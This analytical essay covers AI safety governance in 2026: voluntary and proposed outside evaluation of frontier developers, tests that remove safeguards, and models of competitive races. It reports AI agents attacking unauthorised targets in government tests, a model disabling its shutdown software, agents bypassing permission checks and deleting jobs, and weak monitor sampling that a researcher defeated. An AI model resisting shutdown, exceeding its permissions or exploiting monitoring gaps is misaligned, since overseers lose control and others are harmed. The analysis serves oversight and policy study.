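An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Because no law required either company to admit them, the access the companies then allowed is a test of how much a voluntary pledge can achieve.

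OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the assessment.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
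| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment is still under negotiation |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

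Apollo's terms partly protect its independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

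Critics compare these terms with what an employee can see. Mowshowitz notes that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages on Slack and can speak only to certain people. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also has to approve each member of the research team in many cases, and it can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

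Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's public promise. OpenAI said it fired the three over how they had shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know how it handles outsiders.

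Time matters as much as access. Mother Jones reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, over three visits. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. Four months is a large improvement on six days, but an investigator given selected documents for that long may learn less than one who is as free to look around as an employee.

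Mowshowitz is pleased that the assessments are happening at all, and OpenAI describes them as a first phase. He does not think Anthropic has given full employee-like access either, because both companies have intellectual property to protect. That is a legitimate reason for some limits, but as long as access depends on the company's consent, the company can set those limits as it likes. A law could guarantee a minimum level of access and let a regulator settle disputes about secrecy.

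### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic long supported laws that require transparency. Amodei has said that little else seemed politically possible, but that such laws are no longer enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its framework for federal legislation, would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what California and New York require. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer. A rating and assignment system would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

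At the end of November, Amodei went further and proposed five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A newly trained model could not help to build its successor until a waiting period had passed. Finally, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws but not let a company escape liability for harm just because it had complied with the legislation.

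These principles would have a regulator make the judgements that existing American laws leave to the company. Rost rates America's regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability because the Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before sale and can recall them or withdraw their authorisation. Rost notes that most of those devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess. A frontier model that detects a test and changes its behaviour would be much harder to assess.

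An agency also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal scheme in which a government body would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block it. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would be effective only if the agency had the capacity to finish on time. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released six models a year and an evaluation took one team six weeks, the agency would need at least four full-time teams. That is a modest number for a government, though finding enough people with the right skills might be harder than paying them.

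The most specific of Amodei's proposals is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He likens it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the plan. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, Anthropic's rule would deny it the newest model's help for 12 per cent of that time, and Amodei's proposed legislation would deny it for 50 to 75 per cent. The company could still use its previous model throughout, so the waiting period would slow the loop but not stop it.

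Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers the proposed waiting periods too short and says nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They fear companies would continue as before, but with official approval.

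Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei says he intends to make passing as many of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. As an easy test, Bullock suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support it publicly.

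### Pachocki's shared thresholds

Pachocki's November proposal would set a different kind of limit. Developers would commit not to pass a certain level of capability until they can monitor their models better. A suitable milestone for better monitoring might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. He expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and worries that monitoring will not keep up.

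He wants to base the limit partly on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, L, so that

perplexity = e^L

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the company's measurements on its own code. The last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
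| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Small differences in perplexity go with very large differences in ability. The expected range is only 0.02 wide, so a shared limit near it would need measurements more precise than that. Laboratories that test on different text could easily get results that differ by more than 0.02. A common test set held by a neutral body would help, but any company close to the limit would have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it was. It could also concentrate on improvements made after the initial training, which can raise a model's capability without changing its measured perplexity, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains.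 Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

His proposal is so far only an invitation. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Altman endorsed it, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing. Even if developers agreed, they would need someone to measure their models and a penalty for crossing the limit. Without both, each would face the same $300 million temptation as company A.

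### Objections to outside limits

Large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, and may help to write the rules. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that without start-ups, wealthy incumbents would control the market. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 per cent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 20 per cent at one with $100 million. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million, as SB 53 does for its strictest duties, would cap the burden at 4 per cent. But it would also exempt a small developer that built a dangerous model, so the threshold may need to depend on capability as well as revenue.

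The suspicion extends beyond compliance costs to the companies' motives and the independence of outside evaluators. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that leading open-weight models, many of them cheap and Chinese, trail closed American ones by just over four months. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, thinks American companies want to slow development partly out of safety concerns and partly out of "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, claims that outside evaluators would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

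A company can have a selfish reason to support a good rule, as the example of A and B shows, so a conflict of interest doesn't settle whether the rule is worth having. But the conflict is a good reason to keep the company from writing the details or choosing its own inspector. Von Thun prefers the EU's approach, in which people outside the industry help to decide what is acceptable. Anthropic's ban on financial ties and its proposed system for assigning evaluators would also answer part of Hot Air's complaint, though neither would remove personal connections. Bullock's evidence counts against the usual charge of regulatory capture, because the bill he criticises would have weakened official control over Anthropic as well as its rivals.

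Regulators also make mistakes. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who complains that Amodei talks a great deal about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials with power over it. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (October 2025) proposes instead that developers disclose their safety practices and courts compensate people for harm, with no rules on development itself.

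Disclosure and liability are useful, and Amodei would keep both. Liability is weakest against the largest dangers, because courts normally act after the harm and can't collect more than a company owns. A mistaken approval can also be harder to correct than a mistaken refusal. A regulator can lift an unnecessary block after some months' delay, but nobody can recall weights that have spread across the internet. This is a stronger argument for caution with open releases than for blocking a model that its developer could switch off the next day.

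Foreign competitors may ignore American rules. Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described the difficulty in December 2025, after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong open-weight model with no sign of safety testing. If dangerous models will exist anyway, an American company has less reason to hold back its own.

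Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day halt would use up a quarter of a twelve-month lead and half of a six-month one. If the lead were only about four months, as Mozilla estimated for open-weight models, the halt would use up most of it. Amodei's waiting period would use up less of the lead, since it restricts only what a new model may work on, but the delays would add up if every generation had to wait. He wants tighter export controls on chips to preserve the lead and, eventually, an agreement with China. Transformer also concluded that international agreements had become more urgent. Until there is one, the case for limits in one country depends on keeping them short enough that careless foreign developers don't overtake.

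American antitrust law complicates any plan that companies agree among themselves, because competitors generally can't agree to restrict what they produce, and a good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful, and left that policy question to Congress. Companies that privately agreed to delay products under Pachocki's thresholds could face a similar challenge. Sharing test methods would be easier to defend, and Congress could remove most of the difficulty by setting the limit itself or by authorising companies to coordinate under government supervision.

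## Whether the risk assessment changes when a safeguard is removed

If safeguards justify a release, removing one should sometimes change the developer's conclusion about risk, but a conclusion that rests mostly on judgement may stay the same whatever happens to the safeguards. One test is to remove a safeguard, keep the model fixed, and ask whether the developer would still reach the same conclusion. The model must be fixed because changes to it can affect the assessment too. For example, Anthropic's alignment rating worsened between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but these are different models, so comparing their ratings can't isolate the effect of any safeguard.

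### Three possible answers

Let R be the risk with every safeguard in place, R′ the risk after removing one, and L the most risk the developer will accept. Removing a safeguard does not normally lower the risk, so there are three possibilities.

| Condition | Is the risk acceptable? | The safeguard is |
|---|---|---|
| R′ ≤ L | With or without the safeguard | A precaution |
| R ≤ L < R′ | Only with the safeguard | Decisive |
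| R > L | Neither with nor without it | Not enough |

In the pharmacy example, before the second shop opened, there were 5 poisonings a year with the pharmacist's checks and 100 without them. If the town would accept 20 a year, the checks are decisive, because the risk is acceptable only with them. If it would accept 150, they are only a precaution, though they still prevent 95 poisonings a year. If it would accept only 2, they are not enough.

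Whether the assessment changes depends on the developer's risk limit as much as on the safeguard, and developers rarely publish their limits. Outsiders have to judge from what a developer writes about the risk without a safeguard and what it does when one is missing. They also need to consider the risk rating and the release decision separately, because losing a safeguard might change the rating but not the decision.

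### Why overlapping safeguards can each look removable

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so assessing them one at a time is misleading. Suppose a model receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year and is protected by refusals, a classifier and account checks. Each safeguard misses one request in ten, independently of the others. The developer will accept up to 20 successful dangerous requests a year.

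| Layers in place | Requests that get through | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | Yes |
| Any two | 10 | Yes |
| Any one | 100 | No |
| None | 1,000 | No |

The developer can truthfully claim that the release would still be acceptable if it removed any one of the three safeguards: the refusals, the classifier or the account checks. Removing any two, however, would put the risk over the limit, so once one is gone, both of the others are needed. A company that compared every proposed cut with the original set of three could approve all three cuts and end up with no protection.

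Safeguards can also fail together. If one setting controlled both the classifier and the account checks, a mistake in that setting would raise the number of successful requests from 1 to 100. A good removal test therefore has to include combinations of safeguards, especially those that share a weakness.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk and explained the basis for each rating. Readers can therefore estimate, at least roughly, what each rating would be without the safeguards.

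| Risk | February rating | Main basis for the rating | Likely effect of removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible | No sign of consistent dangerous goals, limited ability to deceive, monitoring | Unclear, because the argument combines the models' traits with monitoring |
| Automated research | Very low | Limited capability | None |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Safeguards for stronger models, limited capability for weaker ones | Large for stronger models, small for weaker ones |
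| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Limited capability | None |

Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known weapons differed between its weaker and stronger models. It believed that its weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. Their safeguards were a precaution. With its stronger models, Anthropic worried most that someone would use a widely known jailbreak to get help over weeks or months. It said that without its safeguards, this would be "a very significant threat model".

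Anthropic's reasoning also indicates that the classifiers are the most important safeguard. Widely known jailbreaks get past the trained refusals of most AI models, so Anthropic did not expect refusals alone to stop a determined attacker and relied on the classifiers. If it had removed only the refusals, its argument would have been weaker but still usable, whereas removing the classifiers would have eliminated most of the argument.

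Anthropic did not know whether the risk without safeguards would have been unacceptable. It wrote that it was highly uncertain whether its stronger models had reached the threshold. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. The margin of error on the second score was 13 points, so the true ratio could plausibly have been between about 2 and 3, a range that includes Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Every participant also made critical mistakes that would have caused the plan to fail. Anthropic's argument depended on the classifiers, but its evidence could not show how much harm they prevented.

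Losing a classifier for a year could also change the risk decisively even if losing it for a day would hardly matter. Anthropic had earlier predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It found this tolerable because building a biological weapon takes a long time. An attacker who needed help on 30 separate days would have to wait about 300 days if the jailbreak worked one day in ten. As of February, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it launched the classifiers, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones its own testers found.

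By February 2026, Anthropic had also put less emphasis on the slower monitors that examine conversations afterwards, because their results were not useful enough to act on. It still rated the risk as very low, so it evidently regarded those monitors as a precaution. As in the numerical example, though, dropping one layer makes the remaining ones more important.

The ratings for automated research and novel weapons depended on Anthropic's judgment of its models' abilities, with no comparable safeguard if that judgment was wrong. METR (2026), reviewing the section on automated research, objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated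 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) repeats the objection about acceleration but does not complain about how Anthropic presented its evidence.

Anthropic feared that extending its classifiers to every use relevant to novel weapons would hold back useful biology. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the loss to society. Four months later, it released Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked, so by then it had accepted much of that loss, at least temporarily.

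In the August report, Anthropic broke the risk from misaligned models into three factors: the probability that a problem occurs, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Removing the safeguards sets the last factor to 1. If they prevented 70 per cent of the harm, removing them would multiply the risk by about 3.3. If they prevented 90 per cent, it would multiply the risk by 10. Anthropic described its chances of preventing harm in words such as "likely", so readers can't tell which multiplier is closer to the true one, or whether either would move the rating above "low".

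In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that these factors are independent. He argues that if a model had a widespread problem that Anthropic had failed to detect, Anthropic would probably also fail to prevent the resulting harm. If so, its monitoring would be weakest when a model had such a problem, which is when monitoring is most needed.

### Eleven months without classifiers

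Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic unintentionally ran something close to a test of removing a safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers failed to run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even an unskilled attacker.

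A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of suspicious traffic, which Anthropic could have used to notice that the blocking was off. Anthropic had written in February that it would regard a classifier outage as somewhat worse than a public jailbreak and that it expected outages to be rare, but the outage for these contractors had already lasted most of a year.

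After discovering the gap, Anthropic revised its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". This is the clearest known case of a developer changing its stated conclusion because a safeguard was missing. The rating had depended on the classifiers, but there is little sign that the company's decisions did. In February, Anthropic had already rated the risk from novel weapons as "low" and judged that its work should continue.

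Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic staff and 378 from red-teaming. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

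The result is reassuring about how often contractors tried to misuse the models, but it is much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have achieved. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, far more than the dozens of queries that Anthropic thinks a weapons project would need. Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. It also thought the discovery made it more likely that there were similar gaps it didn't know about.

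In a smaller incident involving a stronger model, contractors used a stolen access key to reach Mythos Preview, which ran for roughly two weeks without classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned of the access route from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is closer to a deliberate test of removing safeguards. Anthropic explained at launch that the two are the same underlying model, with some blocks lifted in Mythos 5 for trusted partners.

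Fable 5's classifiers route cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests as a result. Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as developing exploits. Removing the classifiers would therefore give Fable 5's customers roughly Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes Anthropic's warning that, without safeguards, Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". In its June system card, Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic held the model back from general release until Fable 5's safeguards were ready. Anthropic's statements and actions both indicate that the classifiers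 were decisive for general release.

The safeguards were not decisive for every release, because Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to partners it has vetted. Vetting provides much of the protection that classifiers provide for everyone else. Fable and Mythos therefore differ in their users as well as their safeguards, so safe use by Mythos partners would not show that the public could safely have the same access.

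Anthropic had deliberately made similar exchanges before. In February, it allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. People with American security clearances could use a version without the classifiers on isolated government networks. The contractors had also been free of the classifiers, but that was a serious failure because many of their vendors had no adequate vetting to replace them.

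The release also did not depend on every block. Anthropic later cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent and kept the model on general sale, so much of the original blocking had been a precaution. Anthropic had blocked broadly at first because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

Records of actual misuse don't show how much the classifiers achieved. Anthropic (2026) reported on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one misuse case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. One would expect this if the safeguards worked, but Fable 5 was available for less than three of those months, attackers may have preferred other models, and the report could only cover misuse Anthropic had detected.

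The blogger also believes that GLM 5.3, which anyone can obtain, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that were true, removing Fable's classifiers would add much less to marginal risk than to the absolute risk from Anthropic's model. The post includes no measurements to support this comparison.

### Tests with the classifiers off

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested how models from both companies behave without some of their usual protections. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers off made unprompted attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

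Astra was therefore more than four times as likely to carry out such an attack in this test. But both models were tested without classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the classifiers would have helped. UK AISI would have to compare Astra's 29.2 per cent with its rate when the classifiers were on. The classifiers might be decisive if they cut the rate to 1 per cent, but would be useless against this behaviour if it stayed the same.

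OpenAI's figures for Astra's ordinary and Daybreak Blue configurations (2.4 and 92 per cent of exploit-writing tasks) come closer to this comparison. The safeguards made a very large difference to what a user could get. But those tasks measure whether Astra will do what a user asks, while UK AISI was measuring attacks that nobody had requested. A safeguard might stop human misuse and still do little about an agent that exceeds its instructions.

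*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an earlier UK AISI test, from late July 2026, in which the institute deliberately gave several models access to the live internet and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten runs, about 8 per cent, the models acted against real targets without permission. Mythos 5, without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without its cyber classifiers, took the other 2. These counts don't allow a fair comparison between the models without the number of runs for each.

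Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents of this kind. It thought its original argument probably still supported "very low" but wanted to allow for more uncertainty. The model's behaviour without safeguards therefore affected Anthropic's assessment of the risk with safeguards. This is reasonable if the tests exposed a tendency that Anthropic had underestimated, because the other safeguards would then have more bad behaviour to stop.

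Astra's release also partly tested how much OpenAI depended on monitoring. The company had found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it released the model and described monitoring as an additional layer. Taken at face value, this means that the other safeguards were sufficient without monitoring. The release was only a partial test because monitoring had been weakened, not removed.

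Monitoring may matter more during training, where OpenAI now requires it for its stronger models. Pachocki's proposed capability limits also depend on improving monitoring. A safeguard that OpenAI treats as an additional layer when it releases a model could therefore be decisive while training that model, or for a more capable successor.

### Models anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove most of its safeguards, as could someone who stole a closed model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to show that the risk would be acceptable without those safeguards.

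OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models without their refusals before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained away the refusals and then tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the help available in biology. OpenAI could therefore treat the refusals as a precaution.

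The method suits the question much better than testing gpt-oss with its refusals intact. Its weakness is that OpenAI had to guess how well future users would modify the model. Someone with better training data or methods might make it more capable years later, and OpenAI could not withdraw the copies. Filtering dangerous material from the training data has a similar limit. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated attacker with a model's weights might be able to undo much of the filtering's effect by training the model further.

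DeepSeek has also set conditions for releasing open weights. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, quotes a rule for models at or beyond the frontier in a particular area of risk. DeepSeek may stop releasing such a model's weights unless its analysis leaves a margin of safety, which it documents internally. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

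However, DeepSeek bases its limits mainly on expert judgement, and outsiders can't check a margin that the company records only internally. Published evidence from Chinese developers is scarce. According to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis analysed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31 models.

Independent tests don't always show how the risk changes when a safeguard is removed. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent. The instruction worked well as a safeguard, but anyone running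 the model can leave it out. Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's service, so its results may not apply to a copy that someone has downloaded and retrained.

### What novices can do in a laboratory

Written tests can overstate how much a model without safeguards would help, because a good plan can still fail in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) provides the best available evidence on this point. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the process of reconstructing a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet.

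Completion rates were almost the same, at 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This result counts against the view that any novice with a mid-2025 model could carry out advanced biology. If the same were true of an actual weapons project, the risk from unskilled users would have been low even without safeguards, and the safeguards would have been mostly a precaution. But so few people completed the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. At the top of the estimated range, AI would have more than doubled the chance of success on a task.

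The trial also can't answer the question for later models or for skilled attackers. In the earlier numerical example, ten skilled people accounted for nearly all the expected successes remaining after safeguards, and Anthropic's doubts about Mythos 5 concern people with expertise and resources. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models is known. A developer could cite the February result to support releasing an older model, but it would need new evidence to argue that a Mythos-class model was safe without its classifiers.

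### Inside the companies

Most evidence about models running without safeguards comes from the developers' own systems. Testers need to switch off some protections to find out what a model can do. This is sensible if the test environment contains the model, but safety then depends mainly on that containment because few other protections are left.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to adjust their risk assessments when they ran models without safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports OpenAI's statement that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on its public products when they broke into three organisations. The safeguards that customers encounter and that system cards describe at length could not have stopped these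 attacks because they were not running.

Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that models often get little safety testing before staff at AI companies use them. He suggested that missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not say which ones. Anthropic's August report included one example of limited testing, involving a model used internally that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web notes that this model had not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a public release.

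Anthropic also took about three months to discover the earliest of its break-ins, which took place in April, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would have caught the incidents.

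Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic monitored little of its internal activity. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of its monitors checked 25 per cent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The blogger found that all the cyber incidents behind the worse misalignment rating had occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. If an agent took 100 harmful steps and the monitor sampled each one independently at that rate, the chance of sampling at least one would be only about 18 per cent, and the monitor would still have to flag that step as harmful.

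Better monitoring can find problems only in the agents it covers. A METR researcher spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the system still did not cover all of its agents.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging or monitoring that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that could act without the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic learned what had happened only because the jobs were missing.

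Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Monitoring had also been its source of evidence about the model's behaviour, so without that safeguard Anthropic could not prevent the damage or fully explain it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks. When it published the August report, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all AI use on sensitive clusters.

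## Whether competition lowers or raises safety effort

Monitoring every agent uses computing power and staff time that a developer could put into its next model. Most theorists expect rivalry to make developers skimp on such safeguards, because a company keeps the benefit of moving faster while much of the possible harm falls on others. Amodei accepts that this happens but believes competition can also improve safety, because being visibly careful may help a company attract staff and customers.

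### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduces a model that much later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

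Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can stay behind and expect a payoff of (1 − e)s. To overtake, it has to choose safety slightly below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. It will stay behind as long as

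(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result without showing these steps.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Most safety it can afford if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

If a leader with an advantage of 0.2 tried safety of 0.6, the follower could overtake with safety of just under 0.4. That would be worth about 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for staying behind, so the leader would lose. Both teams would rather see the other succeed than have a disaster, yet when they are almost level the winner runs a 90 per cent risk of one. (The "significant lead" condition in Anthropic's policy rests on similar reasoning, since a company well ahead can slow down without being overtaken.)

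Reducing e, which measures how much the teams mind losing, also helps. If e were halved, a leader with an advantage of 0.05 could maintain twice the level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce e by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

### More teams and more information

The overall risk depends on how many teams there are and what they know. In the paper, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is low, cutting corners matters more than skill. The paper's formulas give these risks for e = 0.5 and μ = 1.

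| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, because no team can tell when a small cut in safety would decide the race. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or to know each other's as well depends on the values chosen. With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams run a 33 per cent risk in the first case and a 42 per cent risk in the second.

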